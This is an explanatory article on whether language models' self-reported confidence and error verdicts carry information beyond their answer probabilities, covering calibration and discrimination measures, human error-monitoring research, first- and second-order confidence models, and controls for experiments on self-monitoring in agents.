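# Whether language models detect their own errors with information their answer probabilities lack, and what that offers for self-monitoring in autonomous agents

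## How a language model produces an answer and reports confidence in it

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, a decoding rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text. The model produces an answer to a question by repeating this step. A user can then ask the model for its confidence in the answer, or whether the answer is right, and the model generates its reply in the same way. Researchers disagree about whether that reply only restates the probabilities behind the answer or carries information about mistakes that those probabilities lack. Such information would be useful for autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because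 an agent with a signal of its own errors could stop, check its work or ask for help.

### From next-token probabilities to an answer

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, and through them to possible answers. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same answer each time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them, lower values favour the most probable tokens more strongly, and temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

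Take the question "Where was Charles Babbage born?", which Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, use as an illustration. Suppose that a model answers "Cambridge, England", that this makes three tokens, and that the tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, each given the text before it. The probability of the whole answer is their product, about 0.43. Products of this kind shrink as answers grow, since every further token multiplies in another number below one. Researchers therefore usually average the logarithms. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compute the length-normalised answer log-probability for an answer with tokens t₁ to tₙ and a prompt x as

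ℓ̄ = (1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x)

In the example, the natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.105, −0.511 and −0.223, and their mean is −0.280. Exponentiating that mean gives about 0.76, the geometric mean of the probabilities, which we can compare with the geometric mean for a shorter or longer answer.

Answer log-probability has two weaknesses as a measure of confidence. First, greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable whole answer. For example, it would choose a first token at 0.6 over one at 0.4, even if the next tokens had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, giving whole-answer probabilities of 0.30 and 0.36. Second, probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and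 "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question about presidents, but each gets only part of the probability. A low answer log-probability can therefore reflect doubt about the phrasing as well as doubt about the fact.

### Three sources of confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence estimate. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists the usual variants: the probability of a single token, the likelihood of the whole sequence, the length-normalised likelihood, and the inverse perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.76 in the example).

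Agreement across repeated samples is a second source, and its best-known version is semantic entropy. Podolak and Verma sample ten answers to a question, have another model group the ones that mean the same, and compute the Shannon entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If a model is asked where Babbage was born and answers "Cambridge" five times and "London" twice, the entropy is 0.86 bits. Seven identical answers would give zero. Grouping by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as disagreement. The most common answer can still be wrong, and in this example Babbage was most probably born in London.

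The third source is verbal confidence, which the model states when the prompt asks for it. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt offers ten classes, from "No chance" for a probability below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for one above 0.9, while other prompts ask for a percentage. *ConfTuner* (2025), which proposes a way of training models to state their confidence, points out that a statement such as "Confidence: 80%" is itself a sequence of tokens, and that standard training does not explicitly teach models to produce it faithfully. The model picks the "80" using next-token probabilities, just as it picked "Cambridge", but these are probabilities over possible confidence statements, so the stated 80% need not match the probability that "Cambridge" had.

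Comparisons of the three have not produced a consistent ranking. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Tian and colleagues (2023) found verbal scores better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token confidence better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among samples better than verbal confidence. The paper adds that which one does best can depend on the way of measuring, even when the answers stay the same. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that verbal and log-probability confidence measure different things.

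### Calibration, discrimination, detection and correction

Suppose that a model answers "Cambridge" with a stated confidence of 80% and is wrong. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, so this one error doesn't show that the model is poorly calibrated. Discrimination, which Steyvers and Peters (2025) call metacognitive sensitivity in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, is the degree to which a model is less confident in wrong answers like "Cambridge" than in right ones. A model detects errors if, when shown its answers again and asked whether each is correct, it says "no" to wrong answers more often than to right ones, without outside help. To correct the error, the model must also produce the right answer, "London".

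A model can have one of these abilities without the others. If it gets 75% of questions right and states 75% every time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers. Kumaran and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, on 7,227 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. Verbal confidence had a smaller calibration error than the answer log-probability (0.13 against 0.20), but the log-probability was very slightly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

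The measure of discrimination in that comparison was the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and two wrong answers have 0.85 and 0.4, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gemma's AUROC was 0.74 for verbal confidence and 0.76 for log-probability. These figures count a right answer as positive, but researchers also use the AUROC to measure how well confidence predicts the model's later verdict. A score can do well on one and badly on the other, so the reader has to check what counts as positive.

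For yes-or-no verdicts researchers borrow two measures from signal detection theory, a body of statistics for judgements under uncertainty. Let H be the hit rate, the share of right answers that the model confirms, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong answers that it also confirms. In this convention a false alarm is an error that the model missed. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

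where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. Sensitivity, d′, is zero when the model confirms right and wrong answers equally often, and it grows as the two rates separate. The criterion, c, measures the lean towards one verdict and is negative when the model leans towards "yes".

Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. These rounded rates give a d′ of about 1.59 and a c of about −1.26, close to the 1.67 and −1.34 that Kumaran and colleagues report. Sensitivity (d′) is well above zero, but the model still confirmed most of its errors because of its strong bias toward "yes" (c). Reporting only d′ would hide this bias, and for anyone who wants an agent to catch its own mistakes, the share of errors it misses matters at least as much as d′.

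Gemma was even less successful at correcting its errors. When it rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one 97% of the time, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Accuracy over the whole set rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

### Layers, activations and attention

Some of the evidence comes from inside the network. Language models of this kind are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token position, the network holds a long list of numbers, called the activation, which each layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per position. After the last layer, the network converts the activation at the current position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into next-token probabilities.

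Information moves between positions through attention. At each layer an attention unit gives position i a weighted sum of material from other positions,

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ, with j ≤ i

where vⱼ is information computed from the activation at position j, and the weights aᵢⱼ, which add up to one, set how much of it to take. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask. A token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, and never on later ones.

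The mask lets experimenters tell whether a signal arose before a given point in the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the Babbage question, the answer "Cambridge", a line break, and then a request to verify the answer. The activation at the line break can reflect the question and the answer, but not the request. If experimenters can use that activation to tell right answers from wrong ones, the information was present before the request. This argument works only if the request comes last, as it does in Kumaran and colleagues' verification prompt.

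The probabilities for the first answer token are computed at the position just before the answer, so they cannot draw on the finished answer. At the line break after the answer, the network can use all of it. It can still do so when the answer is pasted into a new prompt, because the activations depend only on the tokens in the text so far, not on who put them there. Kadavath and colleagues note that, as a result, a language model typically has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from those that somebody else supplied.

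### From P(True) to verbal confidence

Much of the later work builds on a study by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so the researchers asked them about their own answers in the same format. The model first answers a question freely. A new prompt then repeats the question, shows the answer, and offers "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability the model gives to "(A)" is called P(True). This is also a token probability, but it is for the model's verdict on its answer rather than for the answer itself.

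With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly sat near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. The models were worse at judging their own answers than options written by people. Kadavath and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a model's own answers tend to lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid.

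Their other measure, P(IK), is the estimated probability that the model knows the answer ("I know"), made without seeing a proposed answer. The group sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model, with an extra output, to predict the share that were correct. On unseen trivia questions the AUROC was 0.864. A model trained only on trivia scored 0.624 on school mathematics and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage, so the skill carried over only partly. Kadavath and colleagues also caution that such a predictor may learn which questions are hard for everyone rather than what this particular model knows, a doubt that applies to much of the later work.

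Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) observe in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities, which P(True) and the answer log-probability both require. Repeated sampling works without them but takes much more computation. In Podolak and Verma's experiments, semantic entropy used about fourteen times as many tokens as a plain answer with a stated confidence. Researchers turned to verbal confidence because it adds only a few tokens and works with any model that takes a prompt.

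### The dispute of 2025

Although models' reported confidence is widely used, Podolak and Verma wrote that there was "no scientific consensus" on its source. They cited a finding by Xiong and colleagues that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and, on a second run, a different answer with 95%. These figures cannot both be probabilities of being right. Steyvers and Peters wrote that research on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge had produced mixed results, partly because studies used different methods.

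Podolak and Verma tested two explanations of how a model arrives at its stated confidence. The model might read its confidence from a hidden internal state, or it might have no such state and gain a usable estimate only by writing out alternatives, much as semantic entropy does by sampling. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, a model trained to reason in text before it answers, on 270 questions. When it had to answer immediately, its verbal confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. On the factual questions, about 200 tokens of forced reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. With the longest reasoning, a separate model that saw only the written reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek itself. Podolak and Verma concluded that DeepSeek had no hidden confidence to draw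 on.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that reasoning clearly improved the reports and that, at that length, an outsider could recover most of the useful information from the text. But a poor report does not prove that the network lacks better information, because the model may fail to express what its activations contain. The result also comes from one model and a small set of questions. Gemma reached an AUROC of 0.74 on more than 7,000 trivia questions with a prompt that forbade reasoning.

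The stated confidence could also be a readout of the answer's token probabilities. Or the model could be imitating how its training texts express confidence. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) examines this possibility by tracing whether training texts about the question's content or texts that merely express confidence have more influence on the stated figure. Or the network could evaluate the answer separately after producing it, an idea that researchers took from the study of human and animal decisions.

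## First-order and second-order accounts of confidence

### How people correct their errors without feedback

The idea that a system might evaluate its answer separately goes back to experiments on people who pressed the wrong key. In 1966 the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt published *Error correction time without external error signals*, a study of choice reactions, in which a signal appears and the subject must make the matching response as fast as possible. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) reports that Rabbitt's subjects corrected most of their errors although the display did not indicate them. On average, the corrections were faster than correct responses, even those to a signal that had just been repeated, which are the quickest. The subjects therefore had some internal sign of the error. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (2017) reports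 that they corrected 100% of their errors in a task with ten possible responses, and that external cues did not change the correction times.

Later work measured how early this internal sign appears. In one experiment that Vidal and colleagues cite, corrections followed errors by 179 milliseconds on average, while ordinary correct responses took 382 milliseconds. Muscle activity starts at least 70 milliseconds before a key press, so the correcting movement began roughly 110 milliseconds after the error. Scalp electrodes also pick up a signal, the error negativity, that starts before the wrong press is complete.

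*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reports that Rabbitt himself compared a decision to a committee vote. A hurried subject acts on the first few votes, and the later ones reveal the mistake, so no separate monitor is involved. This fits his finding that people detected fewer errors when the stimulus was shown for less time. A later experiment by Resulaj and colleagues also fits his explanation. Subjects moved a handle left or right to show which way a cloud of dots was drifting, and the dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. Some subjects still changed direction partway, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so they must have been using visual information that had arrived before the movement but had not yet influenced it.

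Yeung and Summerfield also point out that how well people recognize their errors depends on the task. When people make slips in easy tasks under time pressure, they nearly always know it. In hard discriminations, where more time doesn't remove the difficulty, they are often unsure but rarely certain that they were wrong. A language model's wrong answer to a trivia question seems closer to a failed hard discrimination than to a slip, so Rabbitt's high correction rates are a poor guide to what to expect from a model.

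### A decision signal and a confidence signal

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, built a mathematical model that covers both continued vote-counting and separate monitoring. The world is in one of two states, d = −1 or d = +1, for example dots drifting left or right. The subject has a decision signal, X_act, which is a noisy measurement of d, and chooses a = +1 if X_act is above zero and a = −1 otherwise. A confidence signal, X_conf, is also a noisy measurement of d. Both come from a two-dimensional normal distribution,

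(X_act, X_conf) ~ N((d, d), Σ)

where the covariance matrix Σ contains three numbers: the noise in the decision signal (σ_act), the noise in the confidence signal (σ_conf), and the correlation between the two (ρ). Confidence is the probability that the choice was right, given the confidence signal and the choice:

z = P(a = d | X_conf, a, Σ)

Fleming and Daw explain the formula with two people. An actor watches the dots and presses a button. An observer has her own imperfect view of the same dots and sees which button the actor presses, but not what the actor saw. To judge whether the actor was right, she should combine her own view with the actor's choice, because a reasonably reliable actor's choice is also evidence about the dots. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

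P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(X_conf | d) · P(a | X_conf, d)

The first factor is how likely d is, given what the observer saw. The second is how likely the actor was to make this choice if d were the true state, given the same observation. Fleming and Daw propose that people judge their own decisions by the same calculation, as if observing somebody else.

### One signal, continued accumulation, or two signals

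In the first-order version of the model, the decision signal, X_act, is also the confidence signal. With unit noise, the probability that the state d is +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−2·X_act)). A subject with X_act = 0.4 chooses +1 with a confidence of 0.69. A negative X_act makes −1 the more likely state, but it also makes the subject choose −1. Confidence in the chosen option therefore never falls below 0.5, so the subject can be unsure but can never conclude that the other option was right.

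The post-decisional version corresponds to Rabbitt's committee. Evidence keeps arriving after the choice, and the confidence signal is the total, X_conf = X_act + X_new. If the subject with X_act = 0.4 then receives a new sample of −1.5, the total is −1.1 and confidence in the original choice drops to 1/(1 + e^2.2), or about 0.10.

In the second-order version, the decision and confidence signals are partly independent. If both have unit noise and zero correlation, and the subject has chosen +1 while X_conf is −1.5, the confidence signal alone gives odds of e^(−3), about 0.050, in favour of +1. But a decision signal with unit noise leads to the right choice 84.1% of the time and the wrong one 15.9% of the time, so the choice of +1 multiplies the odds by 5.30. This gives odds of 0.264, or a probability of 0.264/1.264, about 0.21, compared with 0.05 without the choice as evidence. The 0.21 is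 higher than the 0.10 of the post-decisional case because the evaluation uses only the fact that X_act was positive, and not its weak value of 0.4.

With these settings, confidence in a choice of +1 falls below 0.5 whenever X_conf is lower than about −0.83, which happens after 57% of wrong choices and 3% of right ones. Correlation between the signals makes errors harder to detect, because noise that leads to a wrong choice tends to distort the evaluation too. At a correlation of 0.6, the share of errors detected falls to about 30%. At a correlation of 1 with equal noise, the two signals are the same, and confidence again cannot fall below 0.5.

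Detection also depends on what the system assumes about its own reliability. Suppose the subject in the worked case believes the noise in the decision signal is 0.5 rather than 1, and so expects to be right 98% of the time. The same X_conf of −1.5 now gives a confidence of 0.68, and the subject does not report the error. Fleming and Daw use such mistaken beliefs to explain overconfidence. Gemma's strong tendency to answer "yes" could have a similar cause. If so, its verdicts would make its confidence signal look worse than it is.

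Fleming and Daw's simulations produce lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones under all three versions, so this pattern can't distinguish between them. Even with a single signal, errors under a strong stimulus mostly come from samples that fell just on the wrong side of zero, which give low confidence. Confidence below 0.5 in a two-way choice is evidence against the first-order version, but both the post-decisional and second-order versions allow it.

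Only the second-order account predicts that making a choice changes confidence even without further evidence. Fleming and Daw found support in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues (2016), who asked people whether a word on the screen solved an anagram they had studied. People's confidence separated right from wrong decisions better when they reported it after deciding than before. In two further experiments, *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) found that people judged their decisions more accurately when they had information about their own response, but the predicted fall in overall confidence appeared only in the second experiment. This evidence is not decisive because, as Fleming and Daw acknowledge, a system that accumulates evidence but forgets some of it would also benefit from learning its own choice.

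### Recall and recognition in language models

Kumaran and colleagues, including Daw, applied the model to error detection in language models. They use the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens as the decision signal and replace X_conf with X_eval, an evaluation the network makes once the answer is complete. They locate X_eval at the post-answer position, the token immediately after the answer. They had already applied the same distinction to verbal confidence, which is first-order if it only reads out those log-probabilities and second-order if it draws on a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

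Kumaran and colleagues use an analogy from memory research to explain how a network could assess its own wrong answer better just after producing it. Naming Babbage's birthplace requires recall, which means reconstructing the answer from a cue. If someone suggests "Cambridge", a person only has to judge whether that answer is right, which is recognition. People who fail to recall an answer can still recognise that a suggested one is wrong, and the two abilities rely on partly different processes in the brain.

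They base the recall side on Meng and colleagues (2022), who traced factual knowledge in language models to particular layers, where the subject's name works like a key that retrieves a stored association. On this view, the answer log-probability measures how cleanly the model retrieves the association, and it can retrieve a false association as cleanly as a true one. The evaluation at the post-answer position would correspond to recognition, because the model assesses the retrieved answer without having to repeat the retrieval.

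The analogy with human recall and recognition makes a second-order signal plausible but is not evidence for one. In people, recall and recognition rely on partly separate brain systems, whereas a language model generates and evaluates answers with the same weights. Recognition can also fail in the cases that matter most, when a wrong answer seems familiar. Babbage studied at Cambridge and later held a chair there, so "Cambridge" is closely associated with his name, and a judgement based on familiarity might accept that answer for the same reason the model produced it.

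### The argument that a first-order system cannot find its errors

Kumaran and colleagues also have a theoretical argument, which would make experiments almost unnecessary if it held in general. They write that a purely first-order system "cannot conclude it erred". With the step they leave unstated written out as the third premise, the argument runs:

1. In a first-order system, the signal that selected the answer is the only source of confidence in it.
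2. Under greedy decoding, that signal is highest for the selected answer.
3. To conclude that its answer is wrong, a system must find some other answer better supported.
4. Therefore a first-order system cannot conclude that its answer is wrong.

Since language models do reject some of their wrong answers, it would follow that they have a second-order signal. The first premise is a definition, so the argument depends on the other two. Both hold in Fleming and Daw's two-way choice, where the chosen option is the one with more support and rejecting one option is the same as preferring the other. Neither holds in general for a model that answers open questions.

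Suppose a model gives "Cambridge" a probability of 0.30 and each of fourteen other towns 0.05. "Cambridge" is the most likely answer, so greedy decoding picks it. But if the probabilities are calibrated, it is wrong seven times out of ten. A system that has only these probabilities can correctly judge that "Cambridge" is probably wrong, without preferring any other town. The third premise is therefore false. With n options, the lowest possible confidence in the most likely one is 1/n, which equals 0.5 only when there are two options.

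Doubt of this kind is enough for error detection in the ordinary sense. Imagine 200 questions with perfectly calibrated answer probabilities, 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half. The model gets 120 right and 80 wrong. If it says "no" to every answer with a probability below 0.5, it rejects 70 of its 80 errors and 30 of its 120 right answers. It therefore accepts 90 right answers (a hit rate of 0.75) and 10 errors (a false-alarm rate of 0.125). That gives a d′ of 1.82, which is higher than the 1.67 that Kumaran and colleagues measured in Gemma. So a d′ well above zero doesn't prove that there is a second signal. The example doesn't show that Gemma works this way, because the invented probabilities separate right from wrong answers somewhat better than Gemma's log-probabilities do (an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.76).

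The second premise fails because greedy decoding can miss the most likely whole answer. Suppose token A (0.6) leads to two answers with overall probability 0.30 each, and token B (0.4) leads to a single answer with overall probability 0.40. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with an answer at 0.30. A system that compared whole answers would reject this answer and could name a more probable one without a second-order signal, but it would have to compute the probabilities of what follows B, which greedy decoding never does. The output distribution therefore contains information that the log-probability of the produced answer lacks.

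Gemma's answers in these experiments were typically one to three tokens long, which leaves less room for greedy decoding to miss the most likely answer. But even when decoding finds the single most probable text, a different answer can be more likely overall if its probability is split among several wordings. For example, the chosen text might have a probability of 0.35, while three wordings of a rival answer have 0.20 each, for a total of 0.60.

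### What survives of the argument

The impossibility claim holds when a model chooses between two single-token answers, such as "true" and "false", and its confidence comes directly from their probabilities. If a model making this choice picks "true" and then gives "true" a probability below 0.5, that lower probability must come from something other than the probabilities it used to choose.

For open questions, a weaker claim about correction still holds. A first-order system can assign low confidence to its likeliest answer, but its probabilities give it no basis for choosing another. If a model replaces such an answer with a better one more often than chance would allow, the original distribution cannot fully explain the improvement. Kumaran and colleagues used greedy decoding so that a better second answer could not be a lucky second draw from the same probabilities. Other explanations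 remain, though. The prompt for the second attempt contains the first answer and the model's verdict on it, and the model computes new probabilities from that longer text. In the case of tokens A and B, a second attempt might also arrive at the answer that greedy decoding missed.

A statistical claim still holds for any number of options. If a system bases its verdict on the output distribution alone, then among answers with the same distribution it must say "no" to right and wrong ones equally often. If it says "no" more often to the wrong ones, it has information beyond that distribution. Experiments can test for this difference, and the main results of Kumaran and colleagues do so by comparing verbal confidence and internal activations with log-probabilities as predictors of the model's verdict.

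### Whether continued processing counts as second-order

A network might show such an advantage merely because it kept processing the same knowledge after answering. In Fleming and Daw's terms, this could count as either first-order or second-order. They allow the confidence signal to be the same neural activity as the decision signal at a later time, and they treat the post-decisional version as a special case of the second-order one. But they also call it a "postdecisional first-order model" and list it separately when comparing the versions' predictions.

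For a language model, the broad reading is more useful. After answering, the network can do further computation using its finished answer, but it receives no late outside evidence of the kind Resulaj's subjects had. The answer can act as a new cue. For example, "Babbage" and "Cambridge" together may bring up his years there as a student, which the question alone did not, and this gives a reason to doubt that he was born there. If the resulting signal helps predict whether the answer is right even when the output distribution is already known, it carries information that the answer probabilities lack, whether or not a separate mechanism produced it.

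Kumaran and colleagues make the stronger claim that the evaluation is "qualitatively distinct" from retrieval. An advantage over log-probabilities cannot establish this, because continued accumulation would also produce one. The test that Fleming and Daw used for people is also hard to apply to language models. Experimenters can ask people for their confidence before and after a choice while keeping the evidence the same. A language model that has not yet answered has not computed the probabilities of the later answer tokens, so its confidence could become more accurate after the answer on either account. To support the comparison with recognition, an experiment would have to show that the evaluation draws on knowledge that was not used to produce the answer.

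## What "beyond the output distribution" means and what an experiment must rule out

### A fixed output that can still inform

Suppose a model answers "Cambridge" to the Babbage question and then states a confidence of 60%. Under greedy decoding, the weights and the prompt determine every token of the self-report, so the model will state 60% every time. An observer who knew the facts and could rerun the network would learn nothing from the 60%. A claim that self-reports go "beyond the output distribution" must therefore mean that they contain information that a particular summary of the distribution leaves out, not information absent from the network and its prompt.

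Let S be that summary, for example the answer log-probability. Let R be the self-report, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The claim is then

I(R; Y | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, R) > 0

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about correctness in bits. Suppose that many answers share the same log-probability and that half of them are right, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about each. The model states high confidence in 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. An answer with high confidence is now right 70% of the time, and one with low confidence 30% of the time, so the uncertainty drops to 0.88 bits. The self-report adds 0.12 bits beyond this S. With a richer S it might add nothing.

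Comparing the two scores separately does not answer this question. Gemma's verbal confidence had a slightly lower AUROC than its answer log-probability (0.74 against 0.76), but it could still add a lot of information if it failed on different questions. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports both a small and a large gain from adding verbal confidence to a score based on sampled reasoning. For Google's Gemini on medical questions, AUROC rose by only 0.002, even though verbal confidence alone reached 0.751. For Anthropic's Claude on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it rose by 0.112.

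### Usable information

Shannon's information theory assumes unlimited computation. Its data processing inequality states that no function of X can carry more information about Y than X itself: I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). A self-report is a function of the text before it, so by this standard it can't carry more information than that text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an intercepted encrypted message to illustrate the problem. The message contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code can't use it.

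Their remedy is to fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions, and define uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any of them can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f, given x, assigned to the actual outcome y. The usable information in X is the amount by which the predictor's loss falls when it is given X. Under this definition, computation can create usable information. Decrypting intercepted messages does so, and a network might do so by turning a question and an answer into a single number that a simple predictor can use.

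Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to several inputs, which gives the quantity that an experiment on self-reports should estimate:

I_V(R → Y | S) = H_V(Y | S) − H_V(Y | S, R)

In practice, researchers train one predictor on S and another on S and R together, then subtract the second loss from the first on questions neither predictor saw in training. Hewitt and colleagues showed with RoBERTa, an older language model, that this method can change a conclusion. Information about parts of speech seemed to decay in later layers when they compared each layer with the plain word embeddings (the model's representation of each word without its context). After giving the embeddings to both predictors, they found that only the information already available from the word itself had decayed.

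### Four claims of rising strength

Different studies use different summaries S, so "beyond the output distribution" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | What S contains | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability claim | The mean log-probability of the answer's tokens | Predict correctness from this number, then add the self-report |
| Token-distribution claim | Also the probabilities of the other tokens at each answer position | Add entropy, the margin between the top two tokens, and the leading alternatives to the baseline |
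| Whole-answer claim | Also the distribution over complete answers, grouped by meaning | Sample many answers and add each group's share to the baseline |
| Privileged-access claim | Also what another reader could infer from the question and answer | Add another model's prediction of correctness to the baseline |

The log-probability claim is the easiest to satisfy, because averaging can hide a single improbable token. Suppose an answer has ten tokens. The token that states the decisive fact has a probability of 0.4, and the other nine each have a probability of 0.99. Their geometric mean is 0.90. A self-report that reflected only the least probable token would outperform this average without evaluating the answer in any other way.

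To test the token-distribution claim, researchers need the probabilities of the alternative tokens as well as those of the tokens the model chose. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, compares verbal confidence with the entropy at each position, which uses the same formula as semantic entropy but covers every token in the vocabulary. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and a single rival has the other 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If fifty rivals have 0.01 each, the entropy is 3.8 bits, although the chosen token's log-probability is the same. In multiple-choice tests, researchers must also decide whether to count probability that falls outside the options. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes token confidence both ways. If a model gives "A" 0.30, the other letters 0.20 in total and ordinary words 0.50, its confidence in "A" is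 0.30 when the ordinary words are counted and 0.60 when they are excluded.

A baseline can sensibly include only part of the token distribution. Gemma 3 27B computes scores for many thousands of tokens from 5,376 numbers, so the complete list of probabilities is in principle usually enough to reconstruct those numbers. A predictor without computational limits could then recover much of what the network had computed at that position, and the test would no longer be about probabilities. The claim that a model has information beyond its output distribution therefore only makes sense for a stated list of features and a stated family of predictors.

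The baseline for the whole-answer claim is agreement among sampled answers. It addresses the problems of wording and greedy decoding, because sampling can reveal a more probable rival that the token distributions along "Cambridge" miss. Researchers should sample at temperature 1, so that the samples follow the model's own probabilities, and should draw many answers. If about half the answers agree, the standard error of that share is 0.16 with ten answers and 0.05 with a hundred. The self-report might reflect this agreement even without sampling. Steyvers and Peters point to a theory of human confidence (Koriat, 2012) in which people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. A model that estimated such agreement internally would satisfy the token-distribution claim but not the whole-answer claim.

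Even a self-report that passes this test may rest on public knowledge. Anyone who knows that Babbage was born in London can reject "Cambridge" without access to the model that gave the answer. Steyvers and Peters describe human introspection as privileged access to one's own thoughts, and the privileged-access claim extends this idea to models. To test it, researchers train another model to predict from the question and answer whether the answer is correct, using the same labelled examples as the other predictors. The self-report has to improve on that prediction. The other model needs at least similar ability, because a weak one would make the test too easy.

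The four claims are cumulative only if each baseline includes everything in the earlier ones, because samples of whole answers don't contain all the detail in the token probabilities. Even then, a self-report can fail the test of one claim and pass the next, because it may help a predictor only when combined with other information, such as how hard the question is. A laboratory should therefore test all four.

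### Controls that apply to every claim

The experiment must judge correctness by an external source, not by the model's own verdict. A model that leans towards "yes" on familiar topics will state high confidence there and later confirm its answers, so its confidence will predict its verdict even if neither is related to errors. The main regressions of Kumaran and colleagues predict the verdict, so they cannot establish any of the four claims by themselves. The measurements must also refer to the same answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* makes this an explicit rule because some comparisons compute token probabilities for the reference answer and compare them with the confidence the model stated in its own answer.

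The baseline must be flexible enough to use S fully. If accuracy rises steeply with log-probability up to some point and then levels off, a logistic regression with a single slope cannot fit the bend. Adding a self-report that was only a curved function of log-probability would then improve the prediction, even though it carried no new information. Splines or decision trees can fit the bend, so such a self-report would no longer help. Xu and colleagues warn that a rich family of predictors can also overfit, so the comparison has to use held-out questions.

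Question difficulty is another possible explanation. A model can learn that it usually gets questions about obscure chemists wrong, and state low confidence in all of them without checking any particular answer. To control for difficulty, researchers can add to the baseline the share of other models that answer each question correctly and an estimate of P(IK), the probability that this model knows the answer. Kumaran and colleagues used P(IK) in this way when they predicted which answers Gemma would change and which changes would succeed. Researchers can also train a text classifier on surface features alone, such as the answer's length, topic and hedging words, to test whether those features explain the result.

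Some self-reports vary too little for any test. Kumaran found that Gemma 4 31B gave a numerical confidence of exactly 100 on more than 98% of MMLU-Pro questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites Dai's finding that more than 78% of responses on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on just three round numbers. A null result from such data is weak evidence about what the network represents. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a finer measure that uses the probabilities of the digits. For example, if the model writes "95", and the probabilities are 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 as the first digit, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 as the second, the expected confidence is 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91. This is an approximation because it treats the digits as independent, although the second depends on the first.

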